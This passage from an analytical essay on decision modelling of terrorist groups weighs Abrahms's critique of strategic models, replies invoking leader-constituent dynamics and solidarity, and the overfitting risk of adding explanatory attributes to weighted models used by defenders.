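Some of these habits are stronger evidence than others. In an earlier study, Abrahms found that none of 28 well-known campaigns had achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. But someone who cares enormously about a goal may pursue it even when success is very unlikely, or may misjudge the odds. Carrying on after a grievance has been settled is harder to explain, because no belief about the odds is a reason to fight for something already won.

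Unclaimed attacks are puzzling only if the attacker doesn't mind being caught. Suppose claiming an attack would add 0.1 to its success score, through publicity and pressure on the government, and 0.2 to the risk of capture. Two attackers with entirely political aims could then make different choices. One with a weight of 0.6 on success and 0.4 on avoiding capture would gain 0.06 and lose 0.08, so he would keep quiet. One with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would gain 0.08 and lose 0.04, so he would claim the attack.

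In *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) reply that Abrahms overreaches. They argue that a strategic account can explain all seven habits if we look inside the group, especially at the relationship between its leaders and its constituents. A leader might, for example, refuse a good offer because he would lose his followers by accepting it. This preserves the strategic model but somewhat weakens the weighted one, since the defender can no longer treat the group as one agent with one list of goals.

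### When an extra attribute explains too much

Another reply is that a weighted model needs orderly preferences, but they don't have to be political. If Abrahms is right, the analyst can add solidarity as an attribute and still use the model. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller do something like this when they turn Abrahms's seven puzzles into six objectives concerning the group's survival, such as averting reprisals by leaving attacks unclaimed.

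The reply works if the new attribute leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. Suppose a member puts 0.3 on success, 0.4 on staying free and 0.3 on solidarity, which he gains by taking part whatever the result. He attacks when

0.3 × P(success) + 0.3 > 0.4 × P(capture).

This attacker goes ahead even with no chance of success, unless the risk of capture is above 75%. Better locks make attacks fail but don't raise the risk of capture, so they alone would not stop him if that risk was below 75%. An attacker who cared only about success and staying free would give up once the locks were good enough, and a defender could look for that difference.

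The six survival objectives are less informative. Each matches one or two of the habits it has to explain, so the list is bound to fit them. Prolonging the group's existence, ensuring its viability, avoiding disbandment and guaranteeing its survival are nearly the same objective, and an analyst who weighted them separately would count it four times. If she also kept political gains on the list, she could explain a group that rejected a peace offer by its wish to survive, and one that accepted by its wish for political gains.

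In the extreme case, the analyst adds an attribute that scores 1 for whatever the attacker did and 0 for everything else. The model then fits every recorded attack but cannot predict future ones. The unobserved attribute described earlier comes close to this.

An analyst can avoid the trap by scoring the new attribute before she looks at the choice. Earlier, a plan with a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.45 risk of capture lost to plan A or plan B by at least 0.05 at every weight. Suppose an attacker picks it anyway, and she suspects that he also values solidarity and gives it a tenth of the total weight. To explain his choice, the plan would have to score at least 0.45 higher on solidarity than whichever of A and B was otherwise better for him. She can ask former members whether it would. If they see no such difference, she has to give up the explanation or defend a larger weight, which would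 affect her other predictions too.

Weights that change with events must also be constrained, because a model in which any event can move any weight by any amount fits every sequence of attacks. The model makes a prediction only if the analyst estimates the group's sensitivity to deaths or arrests from earlier episodes and then keeps that estimate fixed.

Lone attackers are harder to explain by solidarity. Phillips and Pohl cite a count in which lone attackers carried out 1.28% of terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. Abrahms wrote about organisations, so these cases don't refute him. Counting solidarity with people the attacker has never met would let the attribute cover lone attackers, but almost anyone with a cause would then score highly on it, including the many who never attack. It would no longer help the defender tell attackers from non-attackers.
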